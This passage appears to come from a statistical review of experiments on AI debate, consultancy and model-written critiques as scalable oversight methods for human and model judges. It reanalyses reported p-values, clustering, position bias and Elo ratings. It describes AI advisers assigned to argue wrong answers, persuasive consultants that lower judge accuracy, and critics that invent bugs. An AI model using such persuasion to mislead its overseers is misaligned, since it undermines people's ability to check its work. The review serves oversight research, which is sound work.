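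No experiment with human judges has separated these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The most useful experiment would hide the story from judges and compare three conditions: a consultant, quotations from both sides without arguments, and a full debate. If judges scored the same with the quotations alone as with the full debate, debate's advantage would come from two-sided evidence and not from argument.

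It would also limit what the ten points mean for oversight. In these experiments a single quotation can settle a question, and the judge knows it is genuine. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats a concern of Kenton and colleagues that verified quotes and privileged access to the text limit how far experiments on QuALITY can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. When a system's advantage is that it reasons better than the judge, rather than that it has read a story the judge hasn't, the judge may have no such quotation to rely on.

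## Human studies of prior beliefs and of model-written critiques

Judges in the QuALITY experiments started with no opinion about the stories. People who supervise AI systems will often have opinions, some of them wrong, and a protocol that works on a neutral judge could fail on one who has already made up their mind. Two later studies used claims about the real world instead of stories and recorded what judges believed before and after getting help.

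### Ten points again, on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread." They surveyed 650 people online and ended up with 68 judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. For each claim, a judge first answered true or false, then spent about 11 minutes questioning either two debaters or one assigned consultant, and then answered again. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants, and could cite sources that the judge couldn't open. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

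| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points |

Most judges answered between six and nine questions per protocol, so the sessions are clustered. The overall gap would remain significant even with a fair amount of clustering. The percentages correspond to 314 and 269 correct verdicts out of 448, which gives z = 3.15, and the design effect would have to reach 2.6 before p rose above 0.05. Intraclass correlations of 0.1 for judges and 0.1 for claims would produce a design effect of only about 1.9 (this report's calculation). This makes the result more robust than the ten-point gaps that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found.

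At least one of the published tests ignores the clustering. Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, with z = −4.21. A simple test comparing 20 out of 232 with 52 out of 227, treating every session as independent, gives exactly that value. Their mixed-effects models allow for differences between judges but, like the one Michael and colleagues used, have no term for question difficulty.

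The order of the sessions is a bigger problem. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, so the debate judges had more practice. The researchers also chose only 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges' accuracy before any help was only two points higher, so they didn't start out knowing much more about COVID-19, but people who reason carefully about arguments may well benefit more from a debate. Comparing the same 51 people under both protocols would remove the effect of selection but not of practice. Michael and colleagues provide some reassurance, because they collected their consultancies last and also found debate ahead by ten points, so practice alone can't easily explain both results.

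According to the abstract, the improvement was greatest for judges with mainstream beliefs. Their gap of 15.2 points is significant at p < 0.01, while the skeptics' gap of 4.7 points has p = 0.2 in the text but p < 0.01 in a figure caption. Neither p-value is a test of whether the two gaps differ. Rahman and colleagues tested this with an interaction term in a regression and got p = 0.13. The study therefore doesn't establish that debate helps mainstream judges more, although it may well do so.

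The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of claims about climate change. Its abstract reports a lead for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. Since the lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, the lead on climate was presumably about 4. By this report's calculation, detecting a true gap that small at accuracies near 70% takes around 2,100 independent sessions per protocol. The climate result therefore also favours debate, but adds less certainty than a result from a second subject might seem to.

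### One debate per person

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues (2026), almost entirely avoids repeated judgements. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507, each of whom saw one debate or one consultancy. They used ten questions on each of ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules.

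Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and gave up. After three rounds of argument from Claude Opus 4.5, which played every adviser, they either chose again or answered a different question on the same topic, which tested whether what they had learned carried over.

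| Protocol | Sample | Before | After | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 people | 50.56% | 58.43% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

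Most of these p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only data from people who changed their answer. After the debate, 19 people had switched to the right answer and 4 had switched away from it, which gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.0026. For the related question, where the two answers concern different statements, the researchers instead tested final accuracy against 50%.

Carro and colleagues corrected the published p-values with Holm's procedure, within and across protocols, but don't list the tests they included. The values fit a correction over eleven tests (this report's inference): one for each row of the table, plus three for each of two protocols in which judges discussed the debate in a group. Three results share a corrected p-value of 0.028 because Holm's procedure never gives a weaker result a lower corrected value than a stronger one.

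The correction also produces the p-values of 1.0, which don't prove that there was no effect. Before correction, the p-value for the related question was about 0.14. Multiplying it by the number of remaining tests gives more than 1, so the procedure caps it at 1. The researchers suggest that debate's benefit carries over to related questions, since people scored about the same on them as on the original question. But the interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, which is wide enough to include no carry-over.

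The researchers formed the voting groups afterwards, by putting together people from three of the experiments who had read the same debate. Many of the same people therefore count towards both the debate result and the voting results, so the voting results aren't new evidence that debate works. Weighted voting had the highest accuracy in the study, but it got only two more groups right than a plain majority vote (47 against 45).

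### Comparing a significant change with a non-significant one

The paper's first finding is that debate improves accuracy "whereas consultancy does not". This rests on the change being significant for debate but not for consultancy, and it is a common error to infer from such results that two protocols differ. Suppose one protocol raises accuracy by 10 points (p = 0.046) and another by 5 points (p = 0.32), each with a standard error of 5. The difference between them is 5 points, with a standard error of √(25 + 25), or 7.1. That gives p = 0.48, which is hardly any evidence that the protocols differ.

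Carro and colleagues compare the two forms of debate directly but report no such test for debate against consultancy with human judges. Their published reversal rates are enough to make the comparison. After consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Scoring each person's change as +1, 0 or −1, this report calculates:

change under debate = (19 − 4)/92 = +16.3 points

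change under consultancy = (16 − 18)/80 = −2.5 points

difference = 18.8 points, with standard error √(4.9² + 7.3²) = 8.8

The 95% interval runs from about +2 to +36 points, and p is 0.03, so the two changes differ at the usual significance threshold if this is the only comparison. The minimum detectable effect is about 25 points, which is larger than the estimate, so the study was somewhat lucky to detect the difference.

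The two groups started ten points apart. The debate group began at 41.3%, well below chance, so it had more room to rise. Debate finished only 8.9 points ahead (p = 0.24). The conditions also seem to have run as separate surveys, with average pay of £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The same paper has the data for a better estimate. In the two protocols with group discussion, people also read a debate and answered again before the discussion began. Up to that point, they had done the same task as the 92 single judges.

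| Group | People | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | −2.5 |
| Debate, single judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | +16.3 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 | +11.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 | +3.8 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 | +10.2 |

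The headline gain of 16 points is the largest of three attempts at the same measurement. The pooled gain is 10.2 points, with an interval from about 5 to 16, so debate did help these judges. The pooled group's starting point is also much closer to that of the consultancy group.

The remaining imbalance can be handled by comparing like with like. Among people who were right at first, 84% were still right after a debate and 56% after a consultancy. Among those who were wrong at first, 35% were right after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Since 49% of everyone involved started out right, the adjusted gap is

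0.49 × (84.1 − 56.1) + 0.51 × (34.7 − 41.0) = 10.5 points

| Debate minus consultancy | Single judges only | All three debate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in change | 18.8 (p = 0.03) | 12.7 (p = 0.10) |
| Difference in final accuracy | 8.9 (p = 0.24) | 9.9 (p = 0.11) |
| Adjusted for the first answer | 12.2 (p = 0.08) | 10.5 (p = 0.08) |

All six figures are this report's calculations, without correction for multiple tests. The last one is the most trustworthy, and its interval runs from −1 to +22 points. The estimate is close to the ten-point gaps in the other human studies, but this experiment alone doesn't establish that debate beats consultancy.

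Debate was much better than consultancy at not misleading people whose first answer was right, but no better at correcting people whose first answer was wrong. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern. Among their judges who were right and highly confident at first, 27% lost the correct answer after a consultancy and 13% after a debate. The rates at which wrong judges improved didn't differ significantly at any level of confidence. Part of debate's advantage comes from the choice of baseline, since an adviser who chose its own answer would presumably mislead fewer people than one who was assigned an answer.

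### Do people and models really differ?

The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* makes a second comparison of the same kind, between a significant gain for people and mixed results for models. The table below shows the pooled human judges alongside the five commercial models that judged the debates without instructions about what to believe. The counts are this report's own calculations from the published percentages.

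| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.46% | 58.64% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
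| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

GPT-5.2 gained from debate (corrected p = 0.044) and Claude Sonnet 4 lost (corrected p = 0.068). The two changes differ by 11.9 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the evidence that debate affected the models differently is far stronger than the evidence for either change alone. Comparing p-values can obscure a real difference like this one, by suggesting that debate helped GPT-5.2 and did nothing to Claude Sonnet 4, and it can also suggest differences that don't exist.

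The human gain of 10.2 points is clearly different from Claude Sonnet 4's loss of 6.3 (p < 0.001), but not from GPT-5.2's gain of 5.6 (p = 0.17). Most of these models couldn't have gained ten points, because they answered most questions correctly before the debate started. Gemini 3 Flash could have gained seven at most. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash used the debates better than people did, as measured by the share of wrong answers corrected and right answers kept, although there were very few wrong answers.

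To give models more room to improve, Carro and colleagues also told them what to believe, with a true general statement for half the judgements and a false one for the other half. This lowered starting accuracy to about 50%, close to where people began. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001), almost the same gain as the human judges. GPT-4o gained seven percentage points (p = 0.022), and the other three models barely changed. This is an odd test, because Carro and colleagues instructed the models both to keep their assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons.

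Three small open models did get worse without assigned beliefs, and for one of them, Gemma-3-4B, the fall from 72.3% to 47.5% was significant. Much of this came from a bias towards whichever argument appeared first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the correct side went first and 42% when it went second. A model this sensitive to order is weighing the debate poorly, but its bias may not generalize to other weak judges. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, another of the three, did 19 points better with debate than with consultancy on COVID-19 claims.

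The paper also covers more than forty experiments with models and five with people, so the model experiments had more chances to produce a significant result. Its seven families of model tests each have a 5% risk of a false positive. If there were no real effects and the families were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 30%. The test for GPT-5.2 is particularly sensitive to whether its judgements are independent. Its 198 judgements come from 99 questions, each judged with the arguments in two orders, and a correlation of just 0.03 between the two verdicts on a question would push the corrected p-value above 0.05 (this report's calculation).

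A more accurate title would say that debate helped people and some models. There is good evidence that debate harms small models with a strong position bias, but "weaker AI models" is a much larger category.

### Ten topics

Each person saw only one debate, but about nine people in the single-judge group shared each topic. An intraclass correlation of 0.02 in their changes would raise the corrected p-value for debate above 0.05 (this report's calculation). The researchers measured this correlation at up to 0.04 for model judges' final verdicts but have no comparable figure for people. They resampled whole topics to calculate the interval for related questions, and the same method would suit the main result.

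Recruiting more people wouldn't make the topics more varied. For a claim about topics in general, the sample size is ten, and in all ten the true general statement is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress toward it, while the false one is that they haven't. For example, physicists have imaged a black hole, engineers have built exascale computers, and astronomers have confirmed planets around other stars. The debater on the true side can name a machine or a date, while the other has to argue that something doesn't exist. A debate that made people more willing to believe in new technology would therefore score well on this dataset, whether or not it made them better at finding the truth.

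This would be easy to fix by including topics where the exciting claim is false. Having specialists check the statements, which the researchers wrote themselves, would also help. One of the "true" statements is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which a sceptical participant could reasonably dispute. The study supports a claim only about these ten topics. It is still useful evidence for debate without a hidden text, because the human judges improved without verified quotations to rely on.

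### Helping people find flaws

Researchers studied simpler forms of AI assistance for human judges before most of the debate experiments. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer two sets of hard questions while chatting with a language model that could be wrong. The experiment used "sandwiching", an idea from Ajeya Cotra. The model is more capable than the participants, who can't do the task reliably alone, but less capable than the experts, who supply the right answers at the end. The protocol works if the participants can use the model to match the experts.

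People who simply questioned the chatbot gave surprisingly good but imperfect answers. Bowman and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is about right. The full version of sandwiching also carries a statistical risk, because researchers repeatedly test a protocol on participants and revise it. Reporting only the best round would inflate the score, as picking the best of several prompts does. A final round with new questions and new people would avoid this.

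The model-written critiques of summaries that Saunders and colleagues tested helped people find more flaws of every severity, with the largest increase in minor ones. People based most of the flaws they reported on a model's critique, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they used. The number of flaws drawn from critiques was about the same as the number people found without help, so the total rose but less than doubled. People with critiques took slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write down.

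The outcome is a count of flaws, not judge accuracy. People also gave the summaries lower ratings when they had help, but a critic that complained about everything could both raise the count and lower the ratings. The choice of annotators also limits the result. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on data from the same pool of people who later used it, which they describe as bootstrapping their labelers to be more careful. Other annotators might notice different flaws or trust the critic less. In the additive model, the judge term therefore comes from a single pool, however many summaries that pool reads.

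McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code by training critic models to find bugs in code that other models had written. The study is a conceptual replication of the earlier work, with different materials and much stronger models, though it comes from the same company, OpenAI. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review the code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless.

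The margin of error on the 63% depends on how the ratings are spread across evaluators as well as on how many there are. If, for illustration, 20 evaluators made 50 comparisons each, an intraclass correlation of 0.1 would widen the margin from 3 points to 7. That would still exclude an even split, but the size of the advantage would be rather uncertain. Preferring a critique also doesn't verify that it is true, and the critics sometimes invented bugs.

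McAleese and colleagues found that teams of a human contractor and a model critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Counting only the bugs caught would not have shown this benefit of keeping a person involved. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used a weaker model in place of the person and report improvements only when this judge was above a certain level of capability.

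## Experiments with language models as judges

Human judgements are slow to collect, whereas a model judge can give thousands of verdicts in a day. It also keeps no memory of earlier trials, so researchers can show it the same debate twice with the answers swapped. These advantages remove much of the uncertainty from questions and transcripts, but not the uncertainty from the choice of models, prompts and datasets.

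### Twenty-two points on QuALITY

Khan and colleagues ran their protocols with model judges as well as with people. QuALITY is a hidden-text task: only the debaters see the story. With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, debate was far ahead of assigned consultancy:

| Judge | Alone | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The gap between debate and consultancy is 22 points for the model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, and 10 for people. The model's gap is wider because it did especially badly with a lone consultant, not because it did better with debate. It scored 12 points below people with debate and 24 points below them with consultancy, where it barely beat the 50% it would have scored by believing every consultant.

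It is unclear how many questions these figures are based on. An appendix indicates that the chart comparing the protocols used the 47 questions from the human trial, and that a larger set of 400 questions gave the same ranking. But the more exact figure for debate in the text, 75.6%, isn't a possible score for 47 questions judged once in each order, so it probably comes from the 400. If the questions are treated as independent and the protocols as unpaired, the gap is 22 ± 6 points with 400 questions and 22 ± 19 with 47 (this report's calculation). Debate is ahead either way, and 400 questions are enough to settle the ranking for this model on this dataset.

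The researchers also chose their prompts well. They tuned the debater prompts to win debates before a fixed judge, without looking at judge accuracy, because models often concede when told to argue for a wrong answer. A concession gives away the answer, so a prompt that produces many concessions makes the judge look very accurate. Such a prompt also loses debates, so tuning for wins removes this misleading source of accuracy. It also limits the inflation that comes from trying several prompts and reporting the best, since the researchers did not select prompts on judge accuracy, which is the score the paper reports.

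However, the researchers tuned both the consultants and the debaters to be persuasive, and they found that more persuasive consultants make judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters make them more accurate. Optimising both therefore widens the accuracy gap between the two protocols. The 22-point gap was measured with heavily optimised advisers, each choosing the best of 16 candidate arguments per turn, and would probably be smaller with ordinary ones.

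### Which answer comes first

Many model judges favour an answer because of its position. Of the judges Khan and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when swapping the answers changed its verdict, but in about a quarter of those cases it was still over 98% confident.

To cancel the bias, the researchers showed each debate to the judge twice, once in each order, and averaged the verdicts. They had written the debaters' prompts without letters or names for the two sides, so they could swap the sides in a finished transcript without rerunning the debate. Kenton and colleagues report in a footnote, based on private communication, that the correct answer came first whenever Khan's team judged a debate in only one order.

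If the correct answer always came first, a judge that prefers the first answer would score much too well, and a judge that prefers the second would score too badly. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, whose order bias Carro and colleagues measured, averaged 62.5% over the two orders but would have scored 83% with the correct answer always first.

Position bias could also change the ranking of protocols. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often showed more position bias in debate than in other protocols, so a fixed order would shift the debate score more than the baseline. Khan's headline results don't have this problem because they cover both orders, but any experiment that reuses that project's single-order setting would.

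Judging every item in both orders takes twice as much compute, and Kenton and colleagues argue in the conference version of their paper that randomising the order is enough. Randomising gives the same accuracy on average, with slightly higher variance. They are right if the aim is to estimate a mean, but judging in both orders also shows how biased each judge is.

### From win rates to ratings

If people train models to win debates, winning should make the judge more accurate, not just more convinced. Khan and colleagues tested this by measuring how persuasive various debaters were and checking whether the more persuasive ones led judges to the truth more often.

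1. Build debaters of different strengths. The researchers made 20 from four language models. Some versions used best-of-N sampling, the selection step from the human trial, with N candidate arguments per turn. Others revised their arguments after reading a critique.
2. Pair them up. Playing every pair would take 190 matches. A Swiss tournament, familiar from chess, instead matches each player with a close neighbour in the current ranking that it hasn't met yet. Four rounds of ten matches made 40.
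3. Play each match on 291 questions. Both debaters argue each side of every question, because some answers are easier to defend. The share of verdicts a debater gets is its win rate.
4. Convert the win rates into Elo ratings, which are numbers that predict who will beat whom. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted win rate of the first is 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). A computer searches for the set of ratings whose predictions come closest to the observed win rates.
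5. Have each debater argue against a copy of itself on the separate set of 400 questions, and record how often the judge is right.

For instance, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same sampling had a rating of −60. The difference of 201 means that GPT-4-Turbo is expected to win 76% of the time.

Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The researchers also calculated separate ratings for arguing the correct and the incorrect side, and found that the advantage of arguing the correct side grew as debaters became more persuasive. Extra skill therefore seems to help honest debaters more than dishonest ones, which the case for debate depends on.

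The trend is convincing for these models, but the 20 points on the chart aren't independent. Seven debaters are versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3, and the base model is the best predictor of persuasiveness. For a claim about how persuasiveness relates to accuracy across language models, the effective sample size is closer to four than to 20. Accuracy also rose with N within GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, so differences between model families don't explain the whole trend.

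The tournament also doesn't show which of the top debaters is best. The GPT-4-Turbo debaters with best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 sampling all scored between 49% and 51% against each other. With 291 questions argued from both sides, chance alone moves a win rate by about ±4 points (this report's calculation).

A more serious concern is that GPT-4-Turbo both picked the arguments and judged the debates. When GPT-4-Base picked them instead, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately and the link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker. But the upward trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, although nobody had selected the arguments to suit them.

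Results from human judges confirmed this only roughly. In a later batch of 519 judgements, the judges were less accurate after debates by two lower-rated debaters than after debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. But accuracy was almost the same for the two lower-rated debaters, despite their ratings of 79 and −60. The ratings come from model judges, and people may find different arguments persuasive.

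### Where debate didn't help

In an appendix, Khan and colleagues describe earlier work on datasets other than QuALITY. GPT-4 debated itself before a GPT-4 judge on ten benchmarks, with no text hidden from the judge. Debate did worse than a single model answering alone on all of them except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

This comparison was a little unfair to debate because the single-model score was the best of four prompting methods. If the four scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, picking the best would inflate the single-model score by about 3 points on average. That could explain a narrow loss on one benchmark but not a consistent pattern across nine.

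Debate also failed to help a weaker judge, Claude 2, which did no better on tasks such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions, after reading debates between instances of GPT-4 than it did alone. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 couldn't weigh the arguments well enough to benefit. They reported no error bars or sample sizes for this result.

They recommend QuALITY partly because its judges have to rely on the debaters and partly because models rarely concede when they can quote selectively from a long story. These are sensible reasons for choosing a test bed, but they also mean that the 22-point gap comes from a dataset that suits debate, after other datasets had shown no benefit. In the additive model, the dataset term d for QuALITY is probably well above average.

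### Nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues tested the protocols on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants in the main experiment, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. The study took about five million model generations, or more than 4,000 per question.

Three of the nine tasks were hidden-text tasks: QuALITY (from the same pool of 400 questions), yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and hard science questions from a dataset called GPQA, with an expert's explanation hidden from the judge. Five were closed tasks, in which everyone sees the same text: MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA without the explanation, logic puzzles, and school mathematics. In the mathematics task, the judge has to decide which of two short computer programs computes the right answer. One question gives the time Joy needs to read eight pages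 and asks how many hours she will need to read 120. The ninth task used college-level questions with images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

Debate beat assigned consultancy across the tasks. This is the main replication of Khan's result, and it is a conceptual one, since the debater, most of the judges and eight of the nine tasks were new. The comparison between debate and a judge working alone was less consistent:

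| Judge | Debate against judge alone, hidden-text tasks | Debate against judge alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

On the image task, debate and the judge-alone baseline didn't differ significantly (p = 0.11). On hidden-text tasks, judges that could read the article did better than judges that followed a debate about it, even when the judges were weak.

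Kenton and colleagues set two judges aside when interpreting the results on closed tasks. Gemma 7B is probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 is judging copies of itself, so it isn't supervising a stronger model. Results from the other two judges suggest that debate has a small benefit or none. This interpretation is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results, and the two judges they set aside are the ones that did worse with debate.

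The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Even when a debater points out a mistake, the judge still has to understand why it is one. On QuALITY, a genuine quotation often makes this clear, which may be why the benefit is clearer on hidden-text tasks. Of the 12 failures on TruthfulQA, six came from ambiguous questions.

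### What else changed between the two studies

Kenton and colleagues adapted their prompts from Khan's, but they changed a good deal of the procedure:

| | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate arguments per turn in the main debates | 16 | 4 |
| How candidates compete | each is scored separately against a dummy opponent | all four appear together |
| Who picks the argument | usually the same model as the judge | the debater model |
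| Judge's reasoning | thinks step by step before answering | gives only the answer |
| Word limit per turn | 150 for debaters, 300 for consultants | 150 for both |
| Testing both answer orders | shows the same debate twice | generates a new debate for each order |
| Ratings | three-round debates | opening arguments only |

The word limit could explain part of the main result, debate's lead over consultancy. Each debater and consultant gets 150 words, so the judge reads twice as much argument in a debate. Khan's team doubled the consultant's limit to make the totals equal. Their results make it unlikely that length explains all of the lead, at least on QuALITY, but nobody has checked the other eight tasks.

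Kenton and colleagues found that choosing the best of four arguments made debaters more persuasive but didn't make judges substantially more accurate than taking the first argument. They call this a mildly negative sign for training with debate, since best-of-N sampling is a low-compute stand-in for training. But they used fewer candidates than Khan's team, and the model that picked the arguments was usually not the judge. Khan's team had already found that accuracy suffers when the picker and the judge have different preferences. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the trend Khan's team reported.

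The two studies are easier to compare on the number of rounds. In Kenton's study, one round of argument worked about as well as three for both debate and consultancy. In Khan's, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse after two. In both studies, later rounds, where debaters can answer each other, did not measurably help model judges. This is awkward for debate, because its main advantage is supposed to be that debaters expose each other's mistakes. The studies disagree about consultancy, which improved with more rounds in Khan's.

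Khan's and Kenton's studies also differ on whether worked examples help the judge. In Khan's study, two to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 6 points but didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo. In Kenton's, six examples didn't consistently help, and Gemma 7B sometimes failed to give an answer when the examples made its prompt too long. Asking the judges to reason before answering made no difference or made them worse.

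"No significant effect" means little without the size of effect that the study could have found. Suppose that two versions of a protocol lead to different scores on 20% of the questions. Then the minimum detectable effect is

2.8 × √(0.20/n)

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. This gives 11 points for one task with 128 questions, 6 points for the three hidden-text tasks together and 5 points for the five closed tasks (this report's calculation). Averaging over both answer orders would reduce these figures somewhat. The pooled nulls are therefore good evidence against large benefits, but a 6-point gain from worked examples could easily go unnoticed on QuALITY alone.

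### A weaker trend

Kenton and colleagues repeated the test of persuasiveness with five debaters. On hidden-text tasks, more persuasive debaters again led to higher judge accuracy, though the improvement was smaller and less consistent than in Khan's study. On closed tasks, the debaters barely differed in persuasiveness or in the judge accuracy they produced. All five argued more successfully for the correct answer, but the conference version of the paper reports that this advantage grew with persuasiveness only on hidden-text tasks.

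The replication had much less power than the original. It had only five debaters, and a correlation between five points has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Two of the five were versions of Gemini Pro 1.5, so there were really only four models. The ratings were also noisier. The researchers sampled 512 pairings. If that is the total, each of the ten possible pairs of debaters met about 51 times, and chance would move their win rates by ±14 points instead of ±4 (this report's calculation). The researchers changed the fitting method to cope better with small numbers of games, which gives some support to this reading.

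The two studies' ratings aren't directly comparable either. Kenton's formula divides the difference in ratings by 500, while Khan's divides it by 400. A gap of 201 points predicts a 76% win rate on Khan's scale and 72% on Kenton's, so a reader who compares the slopes of the two charts should rescale one first.

Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because they prefer text from their own family of models. With so few debaters, one misplaced rating can noticeably change the slope. The weaker trend gives reason to doubt that Khan's result holds equally well everywhere, but it doesn't show that persuasiveness is irrelevant on closed tasks.

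### Thirty-nine tests

Kenton and colleagues compared protocols with paired permutation tests. In such a test, a computer goes through the questions and randomly either swaps the two protocols' scores or leaves them as they are. If the protocols were equally good, the swapping shouldn't matter. The computer repeats this 10,000 times, and the p-value reflects how often the gap between the protocols after shuffling is at least as large as the real one. This is a good choice because the test pairs the scores by question and doesn't assume that they follow a normal distribution.

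The researchers also handled answer order properly when calculating the study's error bars. They averaged the two verdicts on each question first, so they didn't count the same question as two independent observations.

They report no correction for multiple tests, though. An appendix describes a chart of p-values for differences between protocols, for each type of task and each judge. The design implies the following number of tests:

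| Type of task | Protocols | Pairs of protocols | Judges | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 4 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Closed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Images | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 39 |

Hidden-text tasks have a fourth protocol, in which the judge answers with the article in view. If all protocols were equally good, 39 independent tests would produce about two p-values below 0.05 on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³⁹, or 86%. The real tests share questions and transcripts, so they are not independent, and 86% is only a rough guide.

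The most fragile result is the one most relevant to scalable oversight, because it is the only significant sign that debate helps a weaker judge when there is no hidden text. For GPT-3.5 on closed tasks, debate beat the judge-alone baseline with p = 0.037. Whether this survives depends on the family of tests:

| Family | Tests | Bonferroni threshold | Does 0.037 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This comparison alone | 1 | 0.05 | yes |
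| The two judges that the paper considers most informative | 2 | 0.025 | no |
| All four judges, debate against judge alone | 4 | 0.0125 | no |
| All tests on closed tasks | 12 | 0.0042 | no |
| All tests | 39 | 0.0013 | no |

The family of four comparisons is the fairest one to correct for, because the effect of debate on closed tasks was tested with four judges, and a reader who sees only the favourable result should know about the other three. The full set of 39 includes comparisons whose outcome nobody seriously doubts, such as whether a judge does better with the article than without it, and it makes little sense to penalise the debate result for those.

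The result for GPT-3.5 also fails Holm's less strict correction. In the best case, the findings for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 both have smaller p-values and pass first, but the GPT-3.5 result still misses its threshold of 0.05/2, or 0.025. A looser method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings instead of the chance of any false positive, would set the threshold at 0.0375 in the same case. The GPT-3.5 result would then narrowly pass, alongside two findings that debate made judges worse.

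Failing a correction doesn't mean that debate had no effect on GPT-3.5. The result for Gemini Pro 1.0, with p = 0.1, is hardly different in strength, and the phrase "small or no benefit" suggests that it also leaned towards debate. If so, the two can be combined. Their z-values are about 2.09 and 1.64, and if the correlation between them is 0.5, the combined value is

z = (2.09 + 1.64)/√(2 × (1 + 0.5)) = 2.15, so p = 0.03

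The calculation is this report's own, and it relies on a guessed correlation. It supports a modest benefit for judges of middling ability only if these two judges were chosen before the results were known. A new experiment with its middling judges chosen in advance would be a much better test.

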